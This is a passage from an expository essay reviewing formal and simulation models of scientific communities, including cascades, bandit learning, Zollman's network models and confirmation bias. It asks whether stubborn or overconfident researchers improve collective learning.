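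Whether it is finite depends on how rare strong evidence is, which they measure with an exponent, α. The chance that a researcher's own evidence puts the probability of A below some small number q is roughly proportional to q^α. Evidence that puts A below 0.1% is therefore about ten times rarer than evidence that puts it below 1% if α is 1, and about a hundred times rarer if α is 2. Calibrated people learn efficiently when α is below 1 but not when it is 1 or more.

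Now suppose everyone believes that the exponent for other people's evidence is β. If β is greater than α, they are underrating their colleagues. Arieli and colleagues prove that learning is efficient if β exceeds α by less than 1. They also prove that it is inefficient if β is less than α, because people then overrate their colleagues and copy them too readily, so a wrong herd can last forever. Learning is also inefficient if β exceeds α by 1 or more, because people then trust their colleagues so little that the community never settles, even on the right answer.

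This is because condescending people are less swayed by a long run of identical choices, so they need weaker evidence to break it. After n people in a row have chosen the same option, the chance that the next person breaks the run is, leaving out constant factors, n^(−α/β) if the option is wrong and n^(−(α+1)/β) if it is right. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, after 1,000 choices this is about 1 in 100 for a wrong run and 1 in 10,000 for a right one. Calibrated people would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the wrong run. With these values of α and β, the chances of breaking a wrong run add up to infinity as the run goes on, so somebody is certain to break it, but the chances of breaking a right run have a finite sum, so it can last forever.

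Each condescending researcher chooses slightly worse than she would if she judged her colleagues correctly, but everyone after her benefits from seeing more of her evidence. Almost everyone comes after somebody else, so the researchers who make these slightly worse choices are largely the same ones who benefit.

This result supports the lone enthusiast less than it may appear to, because everyone in the model is equally condescending. The theorem shows an advantage for a community of mildly arrogant people over a community of humble ones, but doesn't cover one arrogant person among humble colleagues. It also establishes only whether the expected number of mistakes is finite. A finite number can still be so large that a field of 500 people might not notice the difference, and Arieli and colleagues leave open how the number changes with the amount of condescension.

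The result also bears on the argument between Dai and the commenters. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) point out that a planner who could dictate how people respond to their evidence could reproduce the benefits of mild condescension without anyone having a false belief. They then consider a planner who can only control how much each person hears about earlier choices and offer money for choosing a particular option, while people are calibrated and choose what is best for themselves. They prove that if these people would learn inefficiently when left alone, no such scheme with a finite budget can make their learning efficient. As the community becomes surer of its answer, the planner has to offer ever larger sums to get anyone to act on contrary evidence. But people seldom collect the money, so a planner who could promise unlimited sums might spend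 almost nothing.

Dai was therefore right that this kind of problem can be hard for calibrated people to solve, at least in theory. But the problem exists only because people can't see one another's evidence, and Brandl and colleagues note that learning would be efficient if everyone could. Scientists publish much of their evidence, so cascade models are most applicable when scientists don't share it, as with hunches, abandoned pilot studies and unreported negative results.

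### Short-sighted learners who share everything

Publishing every result doesn't help if nobody runs the experiment. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a bandit problem in which a new person makes each choice. She sees all the earlier choices and their results, then picks one of two options. She is short-sighted, meaning she picks whichever option looks best to her without considering what later people could learn from her choice.

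In one version, people start with accurate expectations and update them correctly. Suppose they expect A to succeed 60% of the time and B 50%. Banihashem and colleagues prove that there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries B, however many people take a turn. As results from A arrive, A's expected lead over B changes, but its average over all possible outcomes stays at 10 percentage points. People try B only if the lead falls to zero or below. Since the lead can't exceed 100 points, it must stay above zero in at least 10% of cases to keep the average at 10.

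This does no harm if A really is better. But if people's expectations don't rule out any success rate for either option, there is some chance that B is better and nobody ever finds out. The community's expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of people.

Extra starting data on both options reduces the problem only slowly. Suppose each option has already had N trials and people choose the one with the better record. If the two options are almost equally good, the chance that nobody ever picks the better one is at least on the order of 1/√N. A hundred times as much starting data lowers this minimum only tenfold.

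Moderate bias doesn't remove the danger either. Banihashem and colleagues let people rate an option anywhere within a margin of √(η/n) around its record, where n is the number of times people have tried it and η sets how far their views can stray. Biases can differ between people and between options. With enough starting data, there is still some chance that nobody ever picks the better option, even if everyone favours it, because a bad enough start can permanently outweigh a limited preference. Pessimism about both options is no better than having no bias.

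Optimism helps more. An optimist in this model rates every option at the top of its margin, so she adds most to the options people have tried least. Suppose option A has succeeded 55 times in 100 and option B once in four, and η is 1. An unbiased person compares 55% with 25% and chooses A. An optimist adds 10 points to A and 50 to B, compares 65% with 75%, and chooses B. If B has two successes after eight trials, she adds only 35 points to it, rates it at 60%, and goes back to A.

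The community needs only a few optimists, because everyone else can see their results. If 5% of people are optimists, the community may lose about 20 times as much while learning which option is better as it would if everyone were an optimist, but the loss doesn't keep growing as more people arrive. The remaining risk that the community gets stuck falls exponentially as the optimists' η rises. To keep that risk negligible in ever larger communities, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of people.

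The optimist takes an option that looks worse on its record, and later people gain from the result. Her overconfidence is overestimation, but unlike a champion of her own agenda, she overrates whatever people have seldom tried and loses interest as the results come in. Someone who always put B at 75% would go on choosing it after hundreds of failures. Computer scientists program bandit algorithms to behave like very strong optimists because this explores efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues add that a taste for risk could produce the same choices. A calibrated researcher could therefore follow the optimist's rule without believing that B will probably succeed, if she were willing to choose an option that looks worse. The rule also relies on each trial producing a clear result that everyone can read, which a year's work on a research agenda often doesn't.

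## Simulated communities of stubborn scientists

Banihashem and colleagues studied people who each choose once and see every earlier result, whereas real scientists choose repeatedly and hear about only some of their colleagues' work. Models with these features are hard to solve on paper, so philosophers mostly run them on computers. Kevin Zollman's simulations are the main source of the claim that stubborn scientists can help their community, although he began by studying how scientists share results.

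### Four researchers who share too much

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a new treatment and an old one whose success rate they already know. They give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better, respectively. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both of them get misleading results, which are 40% likely if it is better and 60% likely if it is worse.

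If all four see both results, their credences fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody uses the new treatment again, and because using the old one gives them no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two misleading results is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

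Zollman then simulated larger groups in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each scientist hears only from the two next to her. A wheel is a cycle plus one scientist linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. Scientists in cycles found the better treatment most often and those in complete networks least often, but when scientists in complete networks did find it, they found it much faster. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six scientists, those with fewer links tended to be slower but more reliable.

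He had borrowed the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who had found something similar in infinitely large groups. If people stand in an endless line and hear only from their immediate neighbours, they are certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. If everyone also hears from a small "royal family", they may not find it, because the family's bad luck can mislead everyone at once.

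### The 2010 model, step by step

In his 2010 model, Zollman dropped the assumption that scientists know how well the old method works. The rules are simple enough for a reader to program:

1. There are two methods. A succeeds in 49.9% of trials and B in 50%, but the scientists know neither figure.
2. Each scientist has two numbers for each method, α and β, which work like counts of past successes and failures. The computer draws each number at random between 0 and 4. Her estimate of the method's success rate is α/(α + β).
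3. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method with the higher estimate.
4. She sees her own results and those of the scientists she is linked to. For each report of s successes in n trials, she adds s to that method's α and n − s to its β.
5. After 10,000 rounds, the group has succeeded if every scientist favours B.

The two numbers define a beta distribution, a curve that gives the probability she assigns to each possible success rate. The curve is wide when the numbers are small and narrows as they grow. As Weatherall (2025) explains in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, a beta distribution updated on new trials is still a beta distribution. Modellers like this because the program only has to do addition to update her beliefs.

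Suppose a scientist starts with α = 1 and β = 1 for A, an estimate of 50%, and α = 3 and β = 1 for B, an estimate of 75%. She runs 1,000 trials of B and gets 485 successes, a result this bad or worse being likely about 18% of the time. Her α and β for B become 488 and 516, and her estimate drops to 48.6%. A colleague reports 499 successes in 1,000 trials of A, so her α and β for A become 500 and 502, an estimate of 49.9%. She switches to A. She will keep testing A unless it has a very bad run or someone else sends her good results from B.

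Mistakes like this are common because the methods are so similar. If one scientist runs 1,000 trials of A and another runs 1,000 of B, A gets more successes about 47% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) criticises Zollman's results because they depend on the problem being this hard.

They also depend on scientists never trying a method that looks worse. Weatherall notes that if scientists did so occasionally at random, no group would get stuck on A forever. Zollman defended the assumption by arguing that science rewards current success with jobs and grants, and that each scientist would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

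### Weak and strong starting beliefs

With starting numbers between 0 and 4, the three networks ranked in the same order as before, with the cycle best and the complete network worst. A scientist's starting beliefs then count for at most eight trials per method. In a complete network, everyone has seen thousands of trials after one round, so their estimates are almost identical and they tend to switch together. In a cycle, one scientist's unlucky results reach only two others, and somebody further around the cycle is probably still using B. Zollman cautioned against reading much into the size of the gap between networks, since it changes with the difference between the two success rates.

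He then made the scientists more stubborn by raising the upper limit on their starting numbers. Little changed in groups of seven when the limit was 1,000. At about 3,000, the three networks did equally well, though slightly worse than a cycle of flexible scientists. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best at the highest limits.

A stubborn group can safely share every result because no single one moves its members much. Suppose the scientist in the example had started with 3,000 and 1,000 for B instead of 3 and 1. Her initial estimate would still have been 75%, but 485 successes in 1,000 trials would have lowered it only to 69.7%, and she would have continued with B. The simulation draws strong beliefs at random, so a stubborn scientist in it is as likely to underrate a method as to overrate it.

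Stubborn scientists in sparse networks did badly because they saw too little evidence to change their minds. Suppose a scientist starts out as if she had already seen 4,000 successes and 2,000 failures for method A, and the reverse for method B. She then expects A to succeed 67% of the time and B 33%. These starting beliefs carry only as much weight as six experiments per method, but B is better by just a tenth of a percentage point, so even a small remaining bias toward A can keep her using it.

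Suppose also that every experiment comes out exactly at the true rate and nobody else switches. In a complete network of seven, with four scientists on A and three on B, she would switch to B after about 580 rounds. In a cycle, with one neighbour on each method, she would take about 1,500. If both neighbours use A, she gets no results from B, so her estimate of B stays at 33% and she won't switch until one of her neighbours does.

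Most of the extra failures among the stubborn, sparse groups were therefore groups that still disagreed when the simulation stopped. Zollman counted them as failures because 10,000 rounds of experiments is an extremely long time. That seems fair if the aim is for everyone to use the better method. But a divided group is better off than one that has settled on A, because some of its members are using B and it can still learn.

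Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which can come from sparse communication or from stubbornness, but that it shouldn't combine the two. His example was the neglected bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers. His conclusion implies that a community with many stubborn members should share results as widely as possible.

### Scientists with confirmation bias

A strong starting belief matters less as evidence accumulates. Confirmation bias doesn't fade this way, because people keep discounting evidence that conflicts with their current view. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2024) adds confirmation bias to Zollman's 2010 model and keeps the weak starting beliefs.

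When a colleague reports a result, the scientist calculates the probability λ of that exact result, given what she believes about the method. She accepts the report with probability λ^t, where t measures her intolerance, and otherwise ignores it. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 10%, she accepts the report 56% of the time when t is 0.25, 32% when t is 0.5 and 18% when t is 0.75. She never rejects her own results.

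This bias, which Gabriel and O'Connor call moderate, makes scientists ignore a great deal of evidence. An experiment with 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible results, so even the most likely one is improbable. If a scientist has seen a method succeed in 5,000 of 10,000 trials, a report of 500 successes in 1,000 would surprise her least, but its probability is only about 2.4%. With t at 0.5, she accepts that report only 16% of the time, and a report of 550 successes less than 2% of the time. The bias favours evidence that fits her beliefs, but it also reduces communication overall, much as a sparse network does.

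Biased groups settled on the better method more often than unbiased ones in cycles, wheels, complete networks and random networks. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (2026), Gabriel and O'Connor used an updated version of the model to simulate groups of three to 11 scientists who all shared results with one another, with 1,000 groups for each setting. The share of groups that agreed on the better method, B, rose as they increased the bias parameter t from 0 to 0.75. They plot these shares on a scale from 50% to 90%, so the gain from bias can't be much more than 40 percentage points.

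Biased groups took longer to agree. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds. With t at 0.25 or 0.5, Gabriel and O'Connor had to run the simulation for 20,000 rounds before more than 99% of groups agreed, and with t at 0.75, up to 5% had not agreed after 30,000. A group that has to act soon might do better without the bias, even though it would choose the worse method more often.

The gain also depends on the problem. If A's success rate is 47.5% rather than 49.9%, nearly every group gets the right answer without any bias, so bias can add little. If the rates stay close but each experiment has only 10 trials, groups do worse and bias helps them less, which Gabriel and O'Connor hadn't expected. They argue that this happens because small experiments have few possible results, so each result is more probable and the scientists reject fewer of them. This fits the idea that the benefit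 comes largely from reduced communication.

However, they also tried a version in which scientists ignore the details of a report and consider only which method it supports. A scientist who is 80% sure that B is better then accepts a report favouring B with probability 0.8^t, and one favouring A with probability 0.2^t. If t is 0.5, these probabilities are 89% and 45%. She is more likely to accept evidence she agrees with, as people with confirmation bias are, and the group still did better when its members were more biased.

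These findings seem to conflict with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which holds that someone trying to make the best decision should never turn down free evidence. Gabriel and O'Connor answer that Good's theorem applies to one person's decisions. A scientist who ignores a report will on average choose worse methods for a while. But if this keeps her using B, the whole group gets more data on B, and everyone, including her, is more likely to end up with the right answer.

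### When bias divides a group for good

In the versions described so far, a scientist always has some chance of accepting any report, so every group agrees eventually. In their 2024 paper, Gabriel and O'Connor also test a stricter rule, where scientists reject every report whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Some groups then split into two camps, one using A and the other B. The camp using A is so sure of its estimates that it rejects every result that could change its mind, which makes the split permanent.

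The higher the threshold, the more often groups split, and the less often they agreed on either method. At high thresholds, fewer scientists ended up with the right belief on average. At low thresholds, about as many did as without bias, and slightly more did for some group sizes.

A low chance of listening is clearly different from no chance only if a simulation can run for as long as necessary. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that moderately biased groups can also stay divided for a very long time, so the two kinds of bias would look more alike if the simulations stopped at an arbitrary point. Real researchers have deadlines and limited careers. Someone inside a divided field would find it hard to tell whether the other camp is slowly changing its mind or will never listen.

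### Attachment to one's own solution

Scientists often have to search through a huge number of possible designs rather than choose between two methods. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023) modelled this kind of search in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*. In their simulation, a solution is a list of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible solutions, each with a score.

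In the simple version of the problem, each choice affects the score independently, so anyone can find the best solution by changing one choice at a time and keeping the improvements. In the complex version, the effect of each choice depends on ten others. Modellers call this a rugged landscape because someone who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low peak, where changing any one choice lowers the score even though much better solutions exist.

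Each of 100 simulated people starts with a random solution and has four neighbours. At each step, she copies her best neighbour's solution if it beats her own. If none does, she tries a random change to her own and keeps it if it helps. Boroomand and Smaldino then added a "superiority bias", so that people copy a neighbour only if the neighbour's score beats theirs by some margin. The margin varies from person to person, between zero and a limit that Boroomand and Smaldino raised as far as 0.5, on a scale where the best possible solution scores 1.

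This bias can be strong. The scale exaggerates differences between good solutions, so a solution scores only 0.66 if it is 95% as good as the best. At the highest limit, about a third of people holding such a solution would refuse to copy even the best one.

On the complex problem, groups with more bias found better solutions, but they took longer and tried more changes. People who refused to copy kept experimenting with their own solutions, so the group explored more possibilities before it agreed. On the simple problem, bias also made groups take longer and try more changes, but it did not improve their solutions. In an appendix, Boroomand and Smaldino instead tested people who overrated their neighbours' solutions. These people copied one another so readily that they hardly searched, and the group converged quickly.

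This rule comes closer to overconfidence than Zollman's strong starting beliefs do, because it can describe people who overestimate their own solution. But Boroomand and Smaldino point out that it could also describe people who judge every solution correctly and would lose something by switching. A researcher who has spent three years building equipment for one method may reasonably want more than a slight improvement before she abandons it.

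### Transient diversity as the common mechanism

Copying errors helped Boroomand and Smaldino's groups on the complex problem in much the same way as bias did. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino and three colleagues argue that such findings have a common explanation. They claim that any mechanism that keeps a group trying different solutions for longer will improve the solution it finally agrees on.

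Their evidence comes from six families of models, including slot machines, rugged landscapes and evolving populations. In one model, a firm learned more when its employees were slower to adopt its official beliefs. In another, people combine ingredients into potions and then use successful potions as ingredients for better ones. Groups with few links did better than fully connected ones, because different parts of the group discovered different potions and could later combine them.

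Agreement between such different models is good evidence that the effect isn't a quirk of one program. But in all of them, the problem is well defined, people who see two solutions agree on which is better, and everyone wants the same thing. These assumptions may be false of research, and more models that share them can't show what happens when researchers disagree about what counts as success.

The claim is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a group that stayed divided had too much diversity. To make a prediction, they would need to specify in advance how much is too much. The mechanisms also interact, so adding one can harm a group that already has another. Zollman found this with stubbornness and sparse networks, and Boroomand and Smaldino found that groups with both sparse networks and many copying errors often ran out of time.

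In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews ways to maintain diversity, including strong initial opinions and confirmation bias, and warns that many have serious drawbacks. They delay agreement, and some are especially likely to divide a community into lasting camps. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the problem the group faces.

Scientists who ignore others' results may also gain nothing from doing so. Smaldino and his colleagues describe a simulation by the philosopher Jingyi Wu in which a dominant group ignores all of a marginalised group's results, while the marginalised group learns from both groups. The dominant group uses less evidence, so its members disagree for longer and test more. The marginalised group was more likely to reach the right answer than a community in which everyone listens, and the dominant group was less likely to.

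## Where the simulation results fail

Zollman's simulated scientists work in small groups on an unusually hard problem. When other modellers changed the parameters and assumptions, isolation and stubbornness often helped less, didn't help at all, or did harm.

### Easier problems and larger groups

For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's 2007 model, in which scientists know that the old method works half the time. They compared cycles, where each scientist hears from two neighbours, with complete networks. They raised the new method's success rate from 50.1% to as much as 70%, and tried groups of four to 100 scientists and between one and 6,000 trials per scientist per round. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

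With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero at success rates of 52.5% and above. An experiment on the new method is misleading if it produces fewer than 500 successes. The chance of this is 46% if the true success rate is 50.1%, 25% if it is 51%, and 5% if it is 52.5%. If all ten scientists test the new method and pool their results, the chance of a misleading total is still 42% at a true rate of 50.1%, but it is less than one in a million at 52.5%, so a sparse network has almost no misleading evidence to protect the group from.

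Larger groups also have less to gain. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, complete networks found the better method 99.12% of the time and cycles 100%. Cycles took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for complete networks.

Smaller experiments instead increased the cycle's advantage. But Gabriel and O'Connor found that confirmation bias helps less when experiments are small, so evidence that sparse networks help in some situation doesn't show that biased scientists would help there too.

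Rosenstock and her co-authors never found the complete network clearly more accurate in this model. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), scientists sometimes explore by trying the option that looks worse. Complete networks did better there when scientists explored often, and cycles did better when they rarely explored. Both differences shrank when Rosenstock and her co-authors made the better option easier to recognise.

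They also found it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They preferred "more stubborn or exploratory agents" who keep investigating both theories, or stricter standards for how much data a conclusion needs, because everyone could still use all the results. A 2016 draft of the paper called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation", though the published version is milder.

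This supports stubbornness only as an alternative to isolation. Rosenstock and her co-authors did not vary how stubborn the scientists were, but their results suggest that the benefits of stubbornness are limited too. When open-minded groups already find the better method almost every time, stubborn members can add little accuracy and will probably slow the group down. An exploratory scientist tests an option she thinks is worse, whereas a stubborn one keeps testing her favourite, which helps only if others neglect that option.

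### Waiting, criticism and exploration

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed the assumptions of Zollman's 2010 model. Their scientists choose between a true theory and a false one, which start with almost equal success rates. As research goes on, the true theory's rate creeps towards 100% and the false one's towards zero. They then added three features, separately and in combination:

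- **Criticism.** When a scientist learns that the rival theory has done better than she expected, the exchange slightly improves her own theory if it is true and weakens it if it is false.
- **Waiting.** A scientist switches only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
- **A margin.** A scientist switches only if the rival looks better by at least ten percentage points.

These communities always found the true theory eventually, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long they took. On hard problems, communities were efficient if their members either criticised one another or waited before switching theories, and the number of links between scientists often made little difference. In Frey and Šešelja's slides for a talk on the model, the time axis runs to 4,000 rounds on the graph for scientists who do neither, and to 2,000 on the graph for scientists who wait.

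The margin seems to have had the opposite effect. Without criticism or waiting, its graph runs to 30,000 rounds, and adding criticism brings that back to 4,000. Waiting and demanding a margin are both forms of stubbornness, but waiting ends after ten rounds, while a scientist who demands a margin can keep a false theory for as long as the two theories look similar. The model therefore supports stubbornness with a time limit, but gives reason to worry about stubbornness without one, at least when there is no criticism.

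The scientist who waits isn't overconfident either. She already thinks the rival theory is better, but takes some time to see whether her own theory's problems can be solved, much as Popper and Lakatos recommended. Her situation is also easier than that of many real scientists, because Frey and Šešelja assume that work on a false theory gradually shows that it is false and that criticism always favours the truth.

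*The mix matters* combines waiting with different responses to disagreement. Its groups of three to 12 scientists share all their results. Steadfast scientists use their colleagues' data but ignore their opinions. Conciliatory scientists also move towards their colleagues' opinions. One way they do this is by averaging everyone's estimates, after which they all test the same method.

When everyone always tested the method that looked best, steadfast groups found the better one clearly more often than conciliatory groups. When each scientist instead had a 0.5% chance per round of testing the other method, both groups did equally well. Waiting ten rounds before switching helped both, but steadfast groups still did better. With a wait of 50 rounds, steadfast groups of ten were right 95.7% of the time and conciliatory ones 93.1%, with margins of error that overlap slightly.

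This kind of steadfastness is very mild, because the steadfast scientist still responds fully to the evidence. Even so, a little exploration made it unnecessary. But scientists can't always explore. The paper notes that some physics experiments need enormous investments, and that doctors may not be able to ethically give patients a drug they believe is much less effective. In such fields, disagreement about which option is best may be the main source of variety.

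### Members who never change their minds

A scientist who will never change her mind can do much more damage, especially if her results are unreliable. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner added one such scientist to a community of honest scientists, using a model based on Zollman's. They concluded that the community could never converge on the truth.

For example, suppose nine honest scientists have settled on method B, which works 50% of the time. A tenth keeps testing A, which works 49.9% of the time, but her reports show 50.5%. She supplies all the new data on A, so its pooled record climbs until it passes B's, and the nine switch to A. Their honest results then pull A's record back below 50%, and they return to B. They can't settle there as long as she keeps reporting.

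If she reported A's results accurately, her stubbornness would do little harm, since her data would confirm that A is slightly worse. Most simulations that favour stubborn scientists assume accurate reporting. In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, for example, a biased scientist ignores some of her colleagues' reports but never distorts her own. Real overconfident researchers may drop a failed pilot study or read an ambiguous result in their own favour without meaning to deceive anyone. Their colleagues would then receive skewed data from the people least willing to give up the idea.

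One of Holman and Bruner's remedies for biased agents is to let scientists choose whom to trust. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* notes that well-connected communities also cope better with such agents, presumably because each member has more honest data to weigh against the skewed reports.

Zollman has become more cautious about bias. In a 2022 talk, *Is 'scientific progress through bias' a good idea?*, he presented a model in which a community of biased scientists does better than an equivalent unbiased one. But he called such communities "very fragile", because small changes in their social structure can turn them from excellent to "abysmal". For example, he had found earlier that stubbornness and sparse networks work badly together. A funder who wanted to rely on bias would therefore have to get the social structure right and keep it that way.

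### Theories that are hard to judge

The scientists in most of these models can count successes and agree on what a success is. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated scientists who can't judge their theories as easily. Each scientist runs experiments in a world with three to eight variables that is partly patterned and partly noise. Her theory is a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from data. She judges it by how well it fits the data collected so far, while Louis and Dubova can also check how well it fits the simulated world.

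Across 2,301 simulations, scientists systematically overrated their own theories, and they did so by a larger margin as the simulated world became more complex. This happened even when nobody copied anyone else, partly because a flexible theory can fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

Louis and Dubova then varied how strongly scientists preferred to copy theories that seemed successful. A stronger preference improved the worst quarter of theories and made the best quarter worse, while the average hardly changed. Theories also became less varied, so communities discarded bad ideas efficiently but were less likely to find excellent ones. When Louis and Dubova searched for the settings that made theories look most successful, the settings they found ranked around the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

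These findings give some support to people who won't join the apparent leader, at least in fields where one excellent theory matters more than many adequate ones. But they don't favour overconfidence as such. The simulated scientists overrated their own theories under every strategy for choosing whom to copy, and a stronger preference for copying apparent success improved the worst theories. Louis and Dubova also didn't test a few stubborn scientists among flexible ones, because everyone in a given simulation followed the same social strategy.

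Scientists may also disagree about what makes a theory good, as Kuhn pointed out. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) models this with a rugged landscape like Boroomand and Smaldino's, except that two scientists can give the same approach different scores. When all scientists shared the same standards, communities connected in a cycle eventually did better than fully connected ones, as in Zollman's model.

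When scientists' standards differed enough, the best arrangement was a complete network in which they reported everything they had tried, including approaches they had rejected. An approach that is worthless to one scientist may be useful to another, but in a cycle it may never reach her because the scientists in between have no reason to adopt it and pass it on. In the main version of the model, diverse communities with full communication outperformed the best uniform ones once scientists had about a 30% chance of disagreeing over the value of any given component.

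A community like this explores widely even without stubborn members, and would do worse if some members ignored others' reports. However, Michelini and Osorio measure success by how well each scientist's approach satisfies her own standards. This makes sense for climate models that serve different purposes. It would be a poor measure for a question with one right answer, because ten scientists could each be satisfied with a different answer.

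### What models this simple can show

In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), Assaad argues that modellers reach conflicting conclusions partly because they mean different things by communication. He compared three kinds of communication in one simulation, where groups of ten scientists tried to work out whether a hypothesis was true. When the scientists were unbiased, sharing raw data worked best and averaging opinions came second. Announcing only "I believe it" or "I don't" generally made groups less accurate than not communicating at all.

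In Assaad's simulation, every scientist gets a new piece of evidence each round, whatever she believes, so evidence keeps coming even if everyone loses faith in the hypothesis. This removes the main danger in Zollman's model, and with it the main reason to want stubborn colleagues. The case for stubbornness is therefore strongest where people learn about an idea only if somebody believes in it enough to work on it.

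Modellers often defend simple simulations as showing what is possible. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, describes Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's version of this defence. They argue that a model built to show that something can happen need not be checked against data, and that plausibility arguments and simplified historical cases can be enough to justify it.

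This defence works against the claim that a community always does best when each member responds ideally to the evidence, because one coherent counterexample refutes that claim, even one that never occurs in a real laboratory. But people have also drawn advice from these models. Zollman wrote in 2007 that when accuracy matters above all, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals." Whether such advice is sound depends on which conditions hold in a real community.

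Šešelja objects that a new, highly simplified model usually shows only that stubbornness could help under some conditions, not which conditions those are or whether any real field meets them. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, go further and argue that such models are no more informative when modellers claim only that a result is possible. They think the models could provide evidence about real science if they passed two types of robustness test. Šešelja describes these as varying the numbers and varying the simplifying assumptions, and adds that modellers should tie the inputs to data, for example by taking the number of scientists from a real field.

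The broad idea of transient diversity has held up fairly well across many changes of model, but the narrower claim that stubborn scientists are a good way to produce that diversity has not. Whether that claim is true depends on how hard the problem is, how results spread, whether researchers would explore alternatives anyway, and what kind of stubbornness they have. Researchers rarely know all of this about their own field.

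| Condition | Does stubbornness help? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal methods, results shared with everyone, nobody tests what looks worse | Yes, though agreement takes longer | Zollman's 2010 model; Gabriel and O'Connor |
| One method is clearly better | Hardly, since most groups find it anyway | Gabriel and O'Connor |
| Very strong starting beliefs and few links between scientists | No | Zollman's 2010 model |
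| Scientists wait a fixed time before switching | Yes | Frey and Šešelja; *The mix matters* |
| Scientists switch only for a large improvement | It seems to cause long delays unless rivals criticise each other | Frey and Šešelja |
| Scientists sometimes test what looks worse | Ignoring colleagues' opinions adds nothing | *The mix matters* |
| One biased member never changes her mind | No, the group never settles on the truth | Holman and Bruner |
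| The social structure of a biased community changes slightly | It can go from very helpful to very harmful | Zollman |
| Scientists can't easily judge their own theories | Not tested directly; when scientists have a weaker preference for copying theories that seem successful, the best theories are better and the weakest are worse | Louis and Dubova |
| Scientists have different standards | Not tested directly; sharing everything works best | Michelini and Osorio |
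| Evidence arrives whatever scientists believe | Not tested directly; unbiased groups do best by sharing their data | Assaad |

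## Whether the benefit comes from overconfidence or from varied opinions

Zollman's stubborn scientists differ from flexible ones in several ways, so a benefit from stubbornness could have more than one cause. To identify the cause, we need to distinguish four properties of a community. It has varied work if its members test different options, and varied opinions if they disagree about how good the options are. Its members revise slowly if new results change their estimates only a little. They may also be miscalibrated, as overconfident people are.

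Varied work can help without the other three. In Kitcher's arithmetic, the ten researchers do better if they split between the agendas, even when they all agree about the odds. In *The mix matters*, scientists who averaged their opinions did as well as those who kept their own, when each scientist had a small chance of testing the method that looked worse.

In most of these models, the other three help only by producing varied work or keeping it going. For example, different opinions among ten researchers don't help if all the jobs are on agenda A, and miscalibration doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake and works on agenda B.

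Slow revision also fails by itself, because it can preserve differences of opinion but can't create them. Suppose seven scientists all start as if they had seen method A succeed in 3,000 of 4,000 trials and method B in 1,000 of 4,000. They all use A, and their estimate of it slowly falls from 75% towards its true rate of 49.9%. It never falls below their 25% estimate for B, so nobody tests B. Flexible scientists with the same starting estimates would also keep using A, though they would estimate its success rate more accurately.

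### What a strong starting belief changes

In Zollman's 2010 model, the variety of opinions comes from random starting beliefs. A scientist's estimate of a method depends only on the ratio of α to β, her counts of imagined successes and failures, so multiplying both by 1,000 doesn't change it. The simulation draws both numbers uniformly at random between zero and a limit. The spread of starting estimates is therefore the same whether the limit is 4 or 4,000, with about a third of them below 25% or above 75%.

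Raising the limit therefore adds no disagreement at the start and only makes each scientist slower to change their estimate. Suppose two scientists both put a method's success rate at 25%, one with α = 1 and β = 3, the other with α = 1,000 and β = 3,000. Both then see 500 successes in 1,000 trials. The first now has α = 501 and β = 503, an estimate of about 50%. The second has α = 1,500 and β = 3,500, an estimate of 30%. If the method succeeds half the time, the first scientist needs 96 trials from the start to reach 49%, and the second needs 96,000.

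In Zollman's complete networks, where everyone shares results, flexible scientists lose their differences of opinion almost immediately, while stubborn ones keep theirs for many rounds. Stubbornness thus helps in these networks because slow revision preserves differences of opinion that already existed.

Limiting the links between people can also protect a community. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, kept Zollman's weak starting beliefs and simulated communities of up to 96 people choosing between options that succeed 50% and 49% of the time. In communities of 12 or more, people did best after 2,000 rounds when about 35% of the possible links existed. With fewer links, good results spread too slowly. With many more, people in a community of 48 tended to all choose the same option, and at about 78% of possible links everyone chose the worse option in roughly a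 quarter of runs. Jonard and colleagues suggest dividing a community into close-knit groups with a few links between them, so that each group can reach its own view and still learn from the rest.

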